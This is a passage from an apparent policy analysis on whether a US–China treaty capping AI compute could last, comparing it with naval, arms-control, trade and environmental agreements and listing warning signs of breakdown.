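A treaty can also fail because a new government doesn't want it. A ten-year agreement would span at least two American presidential elections. Friedman reports that the Plan A team sees about a 48% chance of its proposed US–China deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and a twenty-year treaty would have only about a 27% chance of avoiding both.

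Friedman thinks Plan A treats the United States as if a worried president could simply command it. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China's government can direct companies more easily, but is badly suited to independent audits. Friedman also objects to the bargain itself, which attracts China by letting its companies catch up. The United States would resist that, but China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

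Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, is similarly doubtful in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (The Indian Express). He argues that companies can't slow down because they are competing with each other, and that rivalry between countries keeps governments from restraining them. He expects cooperation on reporting incidents, shared testing methods and perhaps checks on who may use the most dangerous models.

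Kokotajlo, who leads the Plan A team, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He believes Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. He also thinks Americans have reasons of their own to want a deal, because superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, could help a president take permanent power at home. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials staying in constant contact after their governments sign a treaty, like the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War.

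Starting at home answers the objection about administration well, because officials could learn to enforce limits before another country relied on them. It doesn't solve the problem of elections, because a later Congress could repeal the law. Constant contact would help settle small disputes, but it also depends on governments wanting it. Russia walked out of the CFE consultative group, and the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union broke down soon after the common enemy surrendered.

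The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Plan A team gives the deal, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance. Friedman supports narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that governments can reverse, along with domestic laws that can outlast a change of leadership. A modest cap could grow out of these measures, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether there is time for that.

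### Comparing the cases

| Case | What triggers a change | Default without agreement | Cost of using the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty of 1930, Article 21 | A party's opinion of an outsider's building | The party may exceed its limit | Others may match it | Used three times in the last six months |
| Naval treaty of 1936 | A missed deadline or an outsider's oversize ship | Limits loosen | None for guns; three months' consultation for ships | Limits rose twice before the war |
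| Anglo-German naval agreement | Britain's fleet size; for submarines, Germany's own judgement | Ratio stays, but Germany may build more submarines | A discussion | Germany denounced it in 1939 |
| CFE Treaty | A matching cut by others in the group | Old limits stay | Others give up the same amount | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| GATT escape clause | Serious harm from imports | The country may suspend a concession | Compensation or retaliation | Used rarely; the trade system lasted |
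| Montreal Protocol | A decision by the parties | Existing schedule continues | No direct charge | Limits tightened repeatedly |
| Chemical weapons schedules | A party's proposal | Old list stays | No direct charge | Parties added Novichoks |
| Shipping's Net-Zero Framework | A two-thirds vote | Old rules stay | American threats against supporters | Stalled |
| American computer export limits | A presidential decision | Old limit stays | A report to Congress and a wait | Limits rose repeatedly |
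| Anthropic's pause pledge | The company's own judgement | The company decides | Damage to its reputation | Dropped in February 2026 |

A precise trigger doesn't seem to be enough to make a cap hold. The 1936 gun limit had a clear deadline, which let Japan loosen the limit by doing nothing. Article 21 had a very vague trigger, yet nobody used it for six years. In both cases, the parties' other reasons for cooperating probably mattered more than the wording.

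The Montreal Protocol and the chemical weapons list are the clearest successes. Changing them gave no great power an obvious military advantage over another, and industry had substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals. Neither condition would hold for a compute cap. Hall blames the breakdown of naval limitation partly on the countries and technologies it left out. A compute cap would have similar gaps if it left out a major developer or the compute used to run models.

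We can't estimate from these ten cases how likely a compute treaty is to last. The three naval agreements and the CFE Treaty all ended with a major power outside them, but the naval agreements involved many of the same rivals in the same decade, so the four agreements are closer to two independent cases. Two of the other cases aren't treaties. We also chose the cases partly because they left good records or failed memorably, and a limit that changed quietly is easier to overlook.

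Fearon points out that the cases we can study are also biased, because governments tend to bargain seriously only when they expect to be able to enforce the result. Treaties that looked impossible to verify mostly never reached that stage, so past cases may make enforcement look easier than it would be for AI.

### Warning signs

A reviewer can still look for the conditions that came before trouble in these cases. Some are visible in a draft:

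- The treaty orders a review but doesn't give the number that applies if the review fails.
- The limits depend on a list of members or alliances that could change, and updating the list needs every party to ratify.
- One state loses from almost every scheduled change, and nothing in the treaty allows compensation.
- An exemption is much cheaper to use than the formal escape clause.

Others appear only once the treaty is in force:

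- A party stops sharing data or refuses a routine question, as Japan did in 1938 and Russia did in 2007.
- Governments refuse to approve a change until the other side gives way on an unrelated dispute.
- A party builds far more computing capacity than it can use under the cap. Inspectors could track how many days its idle chips would need to train a model ten times over the limit. If that number fell from 200 to 20, the others would have much less time to respond to a breakout.
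- Leading candidates in an election promise to leave, or a legislature lets the domestic law behind the cap expire.

These signs would also produce false alarms. The United States took almost six years to ratify the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, and the protocol survived. Extra computing capacity may only mean that people are using existing models more.

A reviewer should worry more when several warning signs involve the same state, especially if that state could train a much larger model soon after leaving the treaty. The other parties should respond fastest when a state stops sharing data, because they can then no longer check for the other signs.
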